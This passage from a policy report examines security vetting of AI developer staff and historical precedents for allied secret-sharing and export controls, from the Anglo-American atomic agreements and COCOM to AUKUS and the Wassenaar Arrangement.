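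The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so a developer that required a full clearance would exclude most of its foreign researchers regardless of their records. A limited check could include them, although investigators may struggle to verify the history of someone who grew up in China.

Gekker and colleagues cite North Koreans who obtained remote technology jobs in the United States under stolen identities. Careful identity checks could stop many such hires. The paper also cites Linwei Ding, but he is a weaker example. He joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Repeated checks and monitoring of file access would have been more likely to catch him.

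Even a good check produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 5 work for a foreign service, and a check flags 80 percent of spies but also 5 percent of innocent people. It would flag 4 spies and about 250 innocent employees, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be spies. If the developer checked only the 100 people in its most sensitive posts, it would wrongly flag about 5, few enough to investigate each case properly.

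Governments can recognise each other's clearances under formal agreements, but these don't cover a private company's own checks, so an ally might not accept them. For example, a British developer might approve an engineer with relatives in China after a long interview, while an American partner would reject the same engineer because of those relatives. Partners could agree on common criteria and share only the conclusion of each check, without sending medical and financial records abroad. The receiving country would probably still reserve the right to refuse access to its most sensitive models.

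### Discrimination law and export rules

American law forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin. It makes an exception for jobs with security requirements, but only if a law or a presidential order imposes them. A private developer that rejected Chinese-born Americans on its own initiative could not rely on this exception. Employers also generally may not prefer citizens to refugees or recent permanent residents unless the law or a government contract requires it. Britain's Equality Act also covers nationality, and its national security exception applies only to proportionate measures.

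Export rules can still require an employer to consider nationality. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads controlled technology in California, US law treats this as an export to China, and the employer may need a licence. The main US rules on dual-use technology are based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so someone born in China who has become Canadian counts as Canadian. The rules do not cover US permanent residents or published research.

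Companies can be penalised for applying export rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents. It is safer to identify which technology requires a licence and ask about citizenship only for posts that involve that technology.

The technology subject to export controls can change suddenly. Just Security reports that the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026. When a control covers the technology behind a model, foreign employees may lose access to their own work until the government grants a licence.

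### Universities

Universities publish most of their AI research, so foreign intelligence services have little reason to steal it. But universities also hold unpublished results, work with companies on confidential projects and train the people whom AI developers later hire. Governments therefore worry about undisclosed foreign funding and about visiting researchers who work for foreign armed forces.

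In June 2022 the G7 countries agreed on common principles for research security and integrity. The principles treat openness and security as compatible, and call for measures that are proportionate to the risk and do not discriminate. The G7 added recommended practices in 2024. The G7 documents are not binding, and no body checks whether members follow them.

The EU adopted its own recommendation on research security in May 2024. It calls on member states to support universities with advice and information about threats, and on universities to assess the risks of foreign partnerships. It also proposes a European centre of expertise to help with these assessments. It does not single out any country. Because it is a recommendation, each member state chooses its own measures, and these measures differ widely.

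France requires government approval for access to restricted research areas. The Netherlands opened an advice desk for universities in 2022, and in 2025 it proposed a law to screen an estimated 8,000 researchers and students a year. Britain requires many foreign researchers and postgraduates in sensitive fields to get clearance, but exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other partners. The Guardian reported that Britain refused 1,104 people in 2022, up from 128 in 2020.

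Canada screens researchers by their ties to institutions rather than by nationality. Since May 2024 it has refused federal research grants in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the project is currently affiliated with a listed foreign institution or receives money from one. The original list contained 103 institutions, mostly in China. The United States has told universities that receive at least $50 million a year in federal research money to run security programmes, and bars federally funded researchers from certain foreign recruitment schemes.

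### The cost in talent and openness

The United States depends heavily on foreign researchers. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers come from China, based on where they took their first degree. Six of the eight people who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, were born outside the United States. Publishing the paper let the whole field build on their work.

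Full government background checks can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. A researcher with other offers may not wait. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in a remote place would join a start-up instead. If they moved to a less secure company, the secrets they know would be easier to steal.

### The China Initiative

The best evidence on these costs comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. It produced some serious convictions. In 2021 a jury found Xiaorong You guilty of economic espionage over stolen formulas for drink-can coatings, and she received a 14-year sentence.

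Many other cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions. An MIT Technology Review investigation in December 2021 identified 77 cases, only about a quarter of which involved charges of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT the following January.

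The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then the department's top national security official, said he had found no sign that bias drove the prosecutions, but that the programme had contributed to a harmful perception that the department applied lower standards to cases involving China.

Three studies give some idea of the wider damage. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientists and analysed where they published. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) followed the careers of graduate students. Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied the inquiries into foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran alongside the initiative.

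| Study | Who and when | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, survey | 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, winter 2021–22 | 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% feared doing research, 61% had considered leaving | No earlier survey for comparison, and worried people may have been likelier to answer |
| Xie and colleagues, publication records | Scientists of Chinese descent with US posts, 2010–2021 | Yearly departures rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to China from 48% to 67% | The pandemic and better jobs in China also affected moves |
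| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese graduate students compared with others, before and after 2016 | 16% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme, and 4% less likely to stay after one | Measures US-China tension in general, starting before the initiative |
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with co-authors in China, compared with those with co-authors elsewhere | Their later work had less impact, as measured by citations | Measures the NIH inquiries, and part of the period overlaps the pandemic |

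The studies do not isolate the initiative's effect, and none covers AI companies. But they reach similar conclusions using different methods, so a real loss of talent is likely. The departures also helped China, the country the initiative was meant to counter. Based on figures from Xie and colleagues, about 430 scientists of Chinese descent moved from the United States to China in 2010, and about 1,760 in 2021.

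Chinese research suffered too. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the average quality of the first group's publications fell after the initiative began. This decline came from less cooperation on open research and doesn't show whether theft declined, though someone who cares mainly about slowing Chinese science could still count it as a success.

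### The case for targeted vetting

Supporters of vetting can answer that the China Initiative differed because it prosecuted people for past conduct, often over paperwork, and nobody could be sure which collaborations might lead to charges. When a particular post requires vetting, people know the rules before they accept it. Someone who fails can work elsewhere in the company, whereas several defendants in the China Initiative lost years of their careers before being cleared. Sella Nevo's point that the strictest rules for model weights need to cover only small groups supports this view.

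A developer can also reduce suspicion by applying the same controls to everyone in the same role. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two people to approve risky actions and monitored all staff for unusual behaviour, as Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers. Such controls do not depend on guessing who might be disloyal, and they also work against employees who become spies years after being hired.

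Rules that never mention nationality can still affect mainly one group. Most of the institutions on Canada's original list were Chinese, and questions about foreign relatives affect immigrants far more than other employees. About 550 of the scientists Xie and colleagues surveyed were afraid to do research, far more people than prosecutors ever charged, so a vetting programme could drive away people it would have approved.

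No published study has measured the effect of targeted vetting at a frontier developer. Developers could start to provide evidence by publishing how many people they check, how long the checks take, and how refusal rates differ by nationality. They could also let rejected employees appeal to someone outside the security team. A programme that disproportionately refused people of one nationality, without evidence about the individuals, would repeat the China Initiative's mistake on a smaller scale.

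## How allies have shared military secrets

One country can rely on another's vetting only if it trusts the officials who do the vetting. Governments have faced this problem since the Second World War, when they began sharing weapons technology with allies on condition that the allies protected it. The longest record of such sharing concerns the atomic bomb, which Britain and the United States worked on together, then separately, then partly together again.

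### The Quebec Agreement

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In July 1941 a British committee set out the steps for building a uranium bomb, and British leaders were unenthusiastic when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the Americans had overtaken them and were reluctant to let British scientists into their project, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. By then Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant.

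Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither country would use the bomb or tell third parties about the project without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange information fully. A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve special arrangements for exchanging information about the design and operation of large plants.

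Apart from the rule on third parties, the agreement set no security standard and gave neither government a right to check the other's vetting. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, relied on Britain's assurances about the scientists it sent.

One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that British officials cleared him for atomic work despite MI5's concerns, after his colleague Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. Fuchs began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 and continued from inside the American project from 1943. He had become a British citizen in 1942, so a rule that admitted only British and American citizens would not have kept him out.

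### The cut-off of 1946

Fuchs did not cause the American cut-off. Congress ended most sharing in the summer of 1946, more than three years before anyone exposed him.

Cooperation was already breaking down. In November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American help. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science.

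American officials doubted that they should help build such reactors in a country that would be so exposed in a future war. They also feared that a new agreement, which they would have to register with the United Nations, could upset talks there on international control of atomic energy. The negotiations stalled that spring, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy.

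The spy whose exposure contributed to the cut-off was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory. A Soviet defector in Canada exposed him and a wider spy ring in September 1945. The news became public in February 1946, while Congress was debating its atomic energy bill, and it helped those who opposed any exchange with foreigners. Brown notes that the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information".

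The resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made no exception for Britain, barred the exchange of information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. Anyone who passed such data to someone else to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison, or death if they also meant to injure the United States.

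Congress passed this law without knowing what Roosevelt had promised Britain. Its atomic energy committee learned only in 1947 that Britain had a veto over the bomb's use and was receiving half the uranium from the Congo. Roosevelt had also signed an accord in 1944 promising full collaboration after the war, but never told his officials about it. These secret promises were of little use to Britain once Congress was making the rules.

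Britain responded by secretly starting its own bomb programme in January 1947. The cut-off protected American information but did not stop Britain from getting the bomb.

### Fuchs and the suspended talks

In January 1948 the governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement called the modus vivendi. The United States obtained most of the available uranium and agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as its law allowed.

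The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly and made a closer partnership more attractive. Prime Minister Attlee told Parliament that talks in September had made good progress and would resume on 28 November (Hansard, 1949). On 2 December the general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission said, in remarks that Arneson enclosed with a letter, that getting the most from their joint efforts required a full exchange on all aspects of atomic weapons.

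Meanwhile, decoded Soviet messages had led investigators to Fuchs. He confessed, and the talks stopped when police arrested him. On 1 March 1950, a British judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Historians disagree about how much lasting damage the Fuchs case did. Brown writes that it ended any small prospect of a joint programme, and quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson's remark that the talks went into a "deep freezer". *What's the Context?* (2020), an essay on the British government's history blog, says the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. Both views can be right if the case stopped sharing from expanding but left existing exchanges in place. Brown also says the case ended the modus vivendi, but Arneson's memorandum, apparently written for a conference in December 1953, describes it as still in force.

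Britain tried to win back American trust by introducing "positive vetting" for atomic work. Officials had previously mostly checked names against existing security files, but now they investigated each person's background. In June 1951 Britain, France and the United States agreed on common principles for vetting staff and protecting documents.

The United States, Britain and France checked each other's progress in the autumn of 1952, when officials met for about a week in each of Washington, London and Paris. The Tripartite Group, which held the meetings, reported that each government described its own system and what it had changed since 1951. This was closer to a briefing than an inspection. A British minister later called the arrangement an informal agreement to work to common standards (Hansard, 1954).

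Even close surveillance was unreliable. MI5 had watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped contacting his Soviet handlers. It also intercepted the letters and telephone calls of Peierls, who was innocent. Kassimeris and Price argue that the suspicion damaged the careers and reputations of several other scientists.

### What changed by 1958

Congress first loosened the law in October 1951, after Fuchs's conviction and five months after another Soviet spy, the British diplomat Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union. Maclean had handled atomic energy at the British embassy in Washington. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to share some restricted data if it unanimously judged that doing so would help American security and that the recipient's security standards were adequate. The president had to approve each arrangement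 in writing, and a congressional committee had to receive 30 days' notice.

| Year | What the United States could share with Britain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Research in full, large plants case by case | Consent before telling third parties |
| 1946 | Nothing on industrial uses and no restricted data | International safeguards, which never came |
| 1948 | Information in nine agreed areas | US law had to allow it |
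| 1951 | Data on reactors and fissionable material, but not weapon design | Adequate British security |
| 1955 | Information for defence planning and training | British standards could not fall below those in force |
| 1958 | Weapon design, a submarine reactor and its fuel | The same minimum, and a continued British contribution to common defence |

Britain regained access to American weapon designs in 1958, after testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. These tests meant that the United States had less to protect by withholding designs and more to learn in return. Better security does not explain the renewed access, because Britain had adopted positive vetting by 1952 and, in the agreement published by the FCDO (1955), had promised not to lower its standards, but still had to wait until 1958.

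In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. Prime Minister Macmillan used the alarm in Washington to propose that Britain and the United States pool their efforts, and President Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to change the law. In 1958 Congress allowed exchanges on weapon design only with allies that had already made substantial progress, which at the time meant Britain. The United States required adequate British security, but it chose to share because Britain had its own bombs and both countries faced the Soviet threat.

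The two countries signed the new agreement on 3 July 1958, and the United Nations published it as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959). It forbids either country to let its security standards fall below those in force when the agreement began. Each can limit who sees the information it shares, and the other needs permission to pass it to a third country. Neither has an automatic right to the other's information, because the owner must first decide that sharing it poses no "unreasonable risk" to its security.

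The agreement relied on separate security arrangements and regular consultation, with no role for outside inspectors. Either country could end the exchange of information after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, with a year's notice.

Britain and the United States kept expanding their atomic energy agreement. A 1959 amendment let Britain buy components from the United States, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)*. The arms control journal *Disarmament Diplomacy* reports that a later amendment, under President George W. Bush, updated the rules on personnel and physical security.

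Cooperation also survived further leaks. In January 1961 British police arrested members of a Soviet spy ring that had stolen secrets from a naval research base at Portland, and less than two years later the United States agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles. This leak may have done less damage to cooperation than the one exposed in 1950 because a break would now have disrupted work that both governments valued, whereas in 1950 Washington only had to suspend talks. The difference in what was stolen may also have mattered.

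The United States later offered NATO atomic information on a similar condition. Under the agreement published by Overheid.nl (1965), the Dutch government's legal database, the United States would share it as long as NATO and its members continued to make "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. The *United States Code · Title 42* still contains this condition.

### General security agreements

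Most secrets that allies share are more ordinary, and governments usually share them under a general security agreement, a treaty on how two governments protect classified information they give each other. The treaty doesn't oblige either government to share anything.

Under a typical American agreement, the recipient must protect a document at least as well as the United States would. Only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see it, and the recipient can't use it for another purpose or pass it on without consent. If a document goes missing, the recipient has to report the loss, investigate it and explain how it will prevent another. Security officials from each country can visit the other to see how it protects the information. The owner usually penalizes poor security by sharing less in future.

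The rule on passing information to other countries has caused friction from the start. In January 1950, Britain wanted to discuss what it could release to Commonwealth and NATO countries, and a position paper published by the U.S. State Department treated this as part of a "general problem" of British adherence to the two countries' security agreement.

Disputes unrelated to security can also disrupt these agreements. In August 2019, during a quarrel over trade and wartime forced labour, South Korea announced it would end its agreement with Japan. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement would have expired, and fully restored the agreement in 2023.

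### Japan's secrecy and clearance laws

Japan reformed its laws partly because allies doubted that it could keep secrets. In 2007 Japanese police were investigating the immigration status of a Japanese petty officer's Chinese wife when they found data on Aegis, an American naval air-defence system, at his home. Copies had circulated among naval personnel who were not authorised to see them. That August, Japan and the United States signed a general security agreement.

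The United States expected clearances and penalties that a treaty alone could not create. In December 2013 Japan passed a law protecting specially designated secrets about defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. People who handle these secrets must pass a background check, and leaking one carries up to ten years in prison. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government argued that allies would share more if Japan protected their information better.

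Almost everyone cleared under that law worked for the government. Japanese companies complained that they were missing out on joint projects and foreign contracts because their employees had no recognised clearance. A second law, passed in May 2024 and in force a year later, extended the system to sensitive economic information, such as weaknesses in critical infrastructure and supply chains. Companies can receive this information from the government if their staff pass checks on matters including criminal records, debts, drinking and foreign ties. Staff must consent to the checks, but lawyers' groups worried that employees would find it hard to refuse their employer.

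It is hard to know how much more Japan's allies share as a result, because the exchanges are secret. Japan has joined Britain and Italy in developing a fighter aircraft, but fear of China gave its allies good reason to cooperate anyway. The first law also did not fix everything. In 2023 The Washington Post reported that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's defence networks in 2020, and that American officials later warned that sharing could slow unless Japan secured them. The Japanese government said it could not confirm that any information had leaked. In 2024 its Defence Ministry disciplined staff after finding that uncleared personnel had handled designated secrets.

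### AUKUS and American export licences

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Its best-known project will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, while a second part covers other advanced technology, including AI. American arms export rules, known as ITAR, soon hindered the partnership because they can require a licence even to send an unclassified drawing to an engineer in an allied country.

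In December 2023 Congress offered Australia and Britain an exemption from most of these licences if the US government found their export controls comparable to its own. Australia had to change its law considerably. An act passed in March 2024 created three new offences for acting without a permit: giving controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, passing Australian-controlled goods or technology from one foreign country to another, and providing certain military services abroad.

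An engineer in Australia may now need a permit to show a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office. Exceptions cover basic research, citizens of about 25 friendly countries, and work with the United States and Britain. Some Australian researchers feared that the changes that eased work with those two allies would make it harder to collaborate with everyone else.

Britain needed fewer changes. Its National Security Act 2023 had created offences for passing protected information or trade secrets to foreign powers, and in 2024 the government issued an open licence for exports to its AUKUS partners. The US State Department declined to certify either country in April 2024 but approved both in August, and the exemption began on 1 September.

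The exemption applies only to approved companies and government bodies. Companies still need a licence for a list of especially sensitive technologies, including much missile technology, naval nuclear propulsion and some means of making vessels harder to detect.

The Australian government estimated that the exemption would remove the licence requirement for more than 70 percent of the American defence exports to Australia covered by ITAR. According to a 2025 paper from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, the gains were considerable, but a sizeable share of the trade in sensitive technologies still needed licences. The excluded technologies may be a small part of total trade but a large part of what AUKUS needs, so both claims can be true.

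According to the same paper, differences in clearances and classification have caused more trouble. Some defence companies operate in all three countries, but their branches often can't discuss sensitive work with each other. Clearances also take a long time to approve. The paper calls for deeper integration and gives few figures, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how serious they are. No publicly known leak has tested how the United States would respond if a partner failed to guard technology it received under the exemption.

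### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear agreements were between governments that owned what they shared. The 1946 Act made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and nearly all the plants that produced it. An American president can't offer an ally a company's model weights, or promise that the company will guard them, without a contract or a law that binds the company. AUKUS is a closer parallel, because private companies own much of the technology and each need approval.

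In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together at facilities with extensive security. Belfield argues that this could be more secure and legitimate than separate efforts. The proposal assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. If better methods let smaller groups catch up, guarding a few large sites would protect much less.

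AI developers also employ people from many countries. The wartime atomic bomb project did too, but its foreign scientists could not leave for a competitor that paid more. Security agreements typically require the recipient to get the owner's consent before showing classified information to citizens of a third country. If Britain and the United States applied that rule to AI research, a laboratory in London might need American permission before showing an Indian or French employee a training method that the United States had shared.

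The pace of AI is another problem. AUKUS took three years to get from its announcement to the licensing exemption. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it would fall to about one twenty-third of its starting level in that time, and a list of controlled models based on computing power would be badly out of date. The 1958 rule against lowering security standards would also be too weak for AI, because minimum standards have to rise as attackers improve.

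However, rapid change makes some leaks less serious. A warhead design can stay useful for decades, far longer than a stolen model. The freeze that followed Fuchs's arrest lasted about eight years, which would be far too long a punishment for losing one model.

Finally, general security agreements usually don't cover AI research, because most of it is unclassified. An AI company's training method is only a trade secret unless a government classifies it. Japan's 2024 law has the same limit, since it covers information that the government holds and designates. By contrast, the 1946 Act treated atomic information as restricted data no matter who produced it, unless officials decided it was safe to publish.

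Governments could classify the most sensitive weights and methods, but then developers would have to remove uncleared staff from the work and might be unable to sell the model. Governments could instead follow the less drastic approach of AUKUS and approve particular companies to receive unclassified but controlled technology. That would not cover a model's answers, which developers sell to millions of people, and no earlier agreement had to protect a military secret that the public could query.

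## How supplier countries have controlled dual-use technology

Allied governments that protect their shared secrets can still lose an advantage if their companies sell the relevant equipment to a rival. Much of this equipment has civilian buyers, and if one country refuses an order, a company in another country may fill it. Supplier groups, in which producer countries coordinate their export controls, try to prevent such sales.

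### How a supplier group works

The member countries first agree on a list of items that need an export licence. The entries are technical so that exporters and customs officers can agree on whether an item is covered. One entry might cover chemical reactor vessels above a certain size with a corrosion-resistant lining. Each country writes the list into its own law, and its own officials decide who gets a licence.

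If German officials refuse to let a company sell such a vessel to a foreign firm they suspect of supplying a chemical weapons programme, Germany notifies the other members of the refusal. If the buyer then tries an Italian manufacturer, Italian officials will find the notice, and under a "no-undercut" rule they must consult Germany before approving essentially the same sale. Italy can still approve it, but must first explain why. Many members also have "catch-all" rules, which let officials require a licence for an unlisted item if they learn it is going to a weapons programme.

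Four groups work roughly this way today, one each for nuclear items, missiles, chemical and biological items, and conventional arms together with other dual-use technology. None is based on a treaty or can fine a member. The United States follows these groups' lists but also imposes its own export restrictions, such as sanctions on Iran and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*.

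### COCOM

The model for these groups was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in Paris in January 1950 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. By 1987 it had 16 members, including Japan, according to a text by President Reagan (Reagan Library, 1987).

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes COCOM as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no legal force. COCOM kept three secret lists, for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. A member that wanted to sell a sensitive listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of every other member. The organisation had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

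COCOM members could evade the veto by exporting without asking for approval. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because a French competitor already sold similar machines there. France had never sought COCOM's approval and would not admit to the sales, so COCOM rejected the American sale.

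Members also disagreed about how long the list should be, partly because a longer list would hurt some members' trade more than others'. Trade with the East made up 1.7 percent of American exports but 2 to 6 percent of the trade of the larger European countries. The United States controlled many items that COCOM did not, and claimed the right to license the resale of American goods from one foreign country to another. No other member did this, and some Europeans called it technological imperialism.

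### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

COCOM's best-known failure began with espionage. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, told the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could cut quieter propellers.

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided them. Each machine could move along nine axes at once, which allowed it to shape a curved propeller blade very smoothly. COCOM's rules prohibited the sale of machines with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg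 case* (2014). It later sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for $10.7 million.

Western governments apparently did not notice the sales until 1985. In one account, an employee of the trading firm that had arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to COCOM. In another, the Pentagon inferred the sales after finding that submarines had become quieter. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba itself found that the sales were deliberate and that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised them. The inquiry's report also described burned records and silenced whistleblowers, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

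Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company over $100 million in business. Two top executives of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, and a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

The US Congress went further in 1988. It banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years and added a general rule to the U.S. Code. A foreign company that broke COCOM-based controls and substantially strengthened the Soviet military would lose access to the American market and to government contracts for two to five years. Its parent company would too, unless the parent had not known of the violation and the parent's government had an effective export control system. The rule gave other governments a commercial reason to enforce their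 export controls.

The Reagan administration had opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing in a paper now in the CIA's archives that the reforms under way in Japan and Norway were a more effective remedy. Japan promised to increase the number of export inspectors from 34 to 80 and lengthened the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. Japan made these changes while Congress was debating the sanctions, so the threat probably helped.

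It is unclear how much damage the sale did. A Pentagon official estimated that it saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of work on propellers and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion to counter. King's College London found claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. But even the lowest figure, $1 billion, is about 35 times what the Soviet Union paid for all eight machines.

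How much time COCOM gained overall is just as uncertain. IBM announced its 360 series in 1964, and the Soviet RIAD computers that copied it entered production in the early 1970s. COCOM caused part of that delay, but Soviet factories also struggled to make designs they had already obtained. Members dissolved COCOM in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Khan and the centrifuges

Export controls work best when a buyer needs a complete machine. They are less effective when the buyer can build the machine from parts, as Pakistan did with centrifuges after the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained stolen designs and a list of suppliers.

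From 1972 Khan worked in Amsterdam for an engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Dutch enrichment plant, helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in 1975 after he aroused suspicion, but nobody arrested him, and that December he left for Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could watch him.

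Pakistan then bought many of the parts legally. The supplier lists of the 1970s covered few individual components, so a company in Britain could sell Pakistan the inverters that regulate a centrifuge's motor. Britain restricted inverters only after a member of parliament asked about the sales in 1978. The same year France, under American pressure, backed out of building a plant in Pakistan that would have extracted plutonium for a bomb. Suppliers could stop a large, conspicuous project much more easily than a series of small purchases.

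Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan's return, and it tested several in 1998. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990, once Soviet troops had left. Meanwhile, Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

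Nuclear supplier controls grew mostly in response to failures. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, the main suppliers began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought dual-use equipment for a secret bomb programme, so in 1992 the group added a list of dual-use items to its controls. A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network became public in 2003 and 2004, and the UN Security Council then required all states to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

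### The Australia Group

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies, often legally. Australia called a meeting of 15 countries in Brussels in June 1985 to compare their controls, and the resulting Australia Group now has more than 40 members. Members control exports of the chemical ingredients, pathogens, and equipment on the group's lists, including reactor vessels and fermenters. If one member has refused an export, the others agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first.

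Most of these items are much harder to control than a centrifuge. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat shipped over 1,000 tonnes of it to Iraq in the 1980s. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

The controls made Iraq's purchases slower and more expensive, and Iraq began building plants to make the ingredients itself. Export controls also don't cover domestic sales. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, bought its chemicals inside Japan, a founding member of the Australia Group.

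The Australia Group has a large advantage over any group that might control AI, because treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright and the group's members only have to agree on which buyers are likely to break the ban. Nobody has banned frontier AI, and its suppliers would have to refuse customers who want it for the same purposes as everyone else.

### Wassenaar and intrusion software

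The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. Members tell each other when they refuse a sale, but another member can approve the same sale without first consulting the one that refused it, and only has to report the approval afterwards.

Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list require consensus, so one member can block them. Russia has blocked many proposed updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. From 2023 several members, including Britain, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, introduced similar national controls on technologies such as quantum computers without waiting for the group. This is faster, but exporters face rules that differ in detail and take effect at different times.

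In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control products related to "intrusion software", which gets around a device's protections to extract data or take control. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

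The wording caused trouble because attackers and defenders use much the same tools. It covered systems for creating and operating spyware and the technology for developing it, but not the spyware itself. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, some for its own engineers to talk to one another. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty.

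The department abandoned its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the control with the other members. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing software flaws and responding to attacks. American rules took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The EU had applied the control since the end of 2014, but that did not stop the trade. Italy, for example, gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it in 2016.

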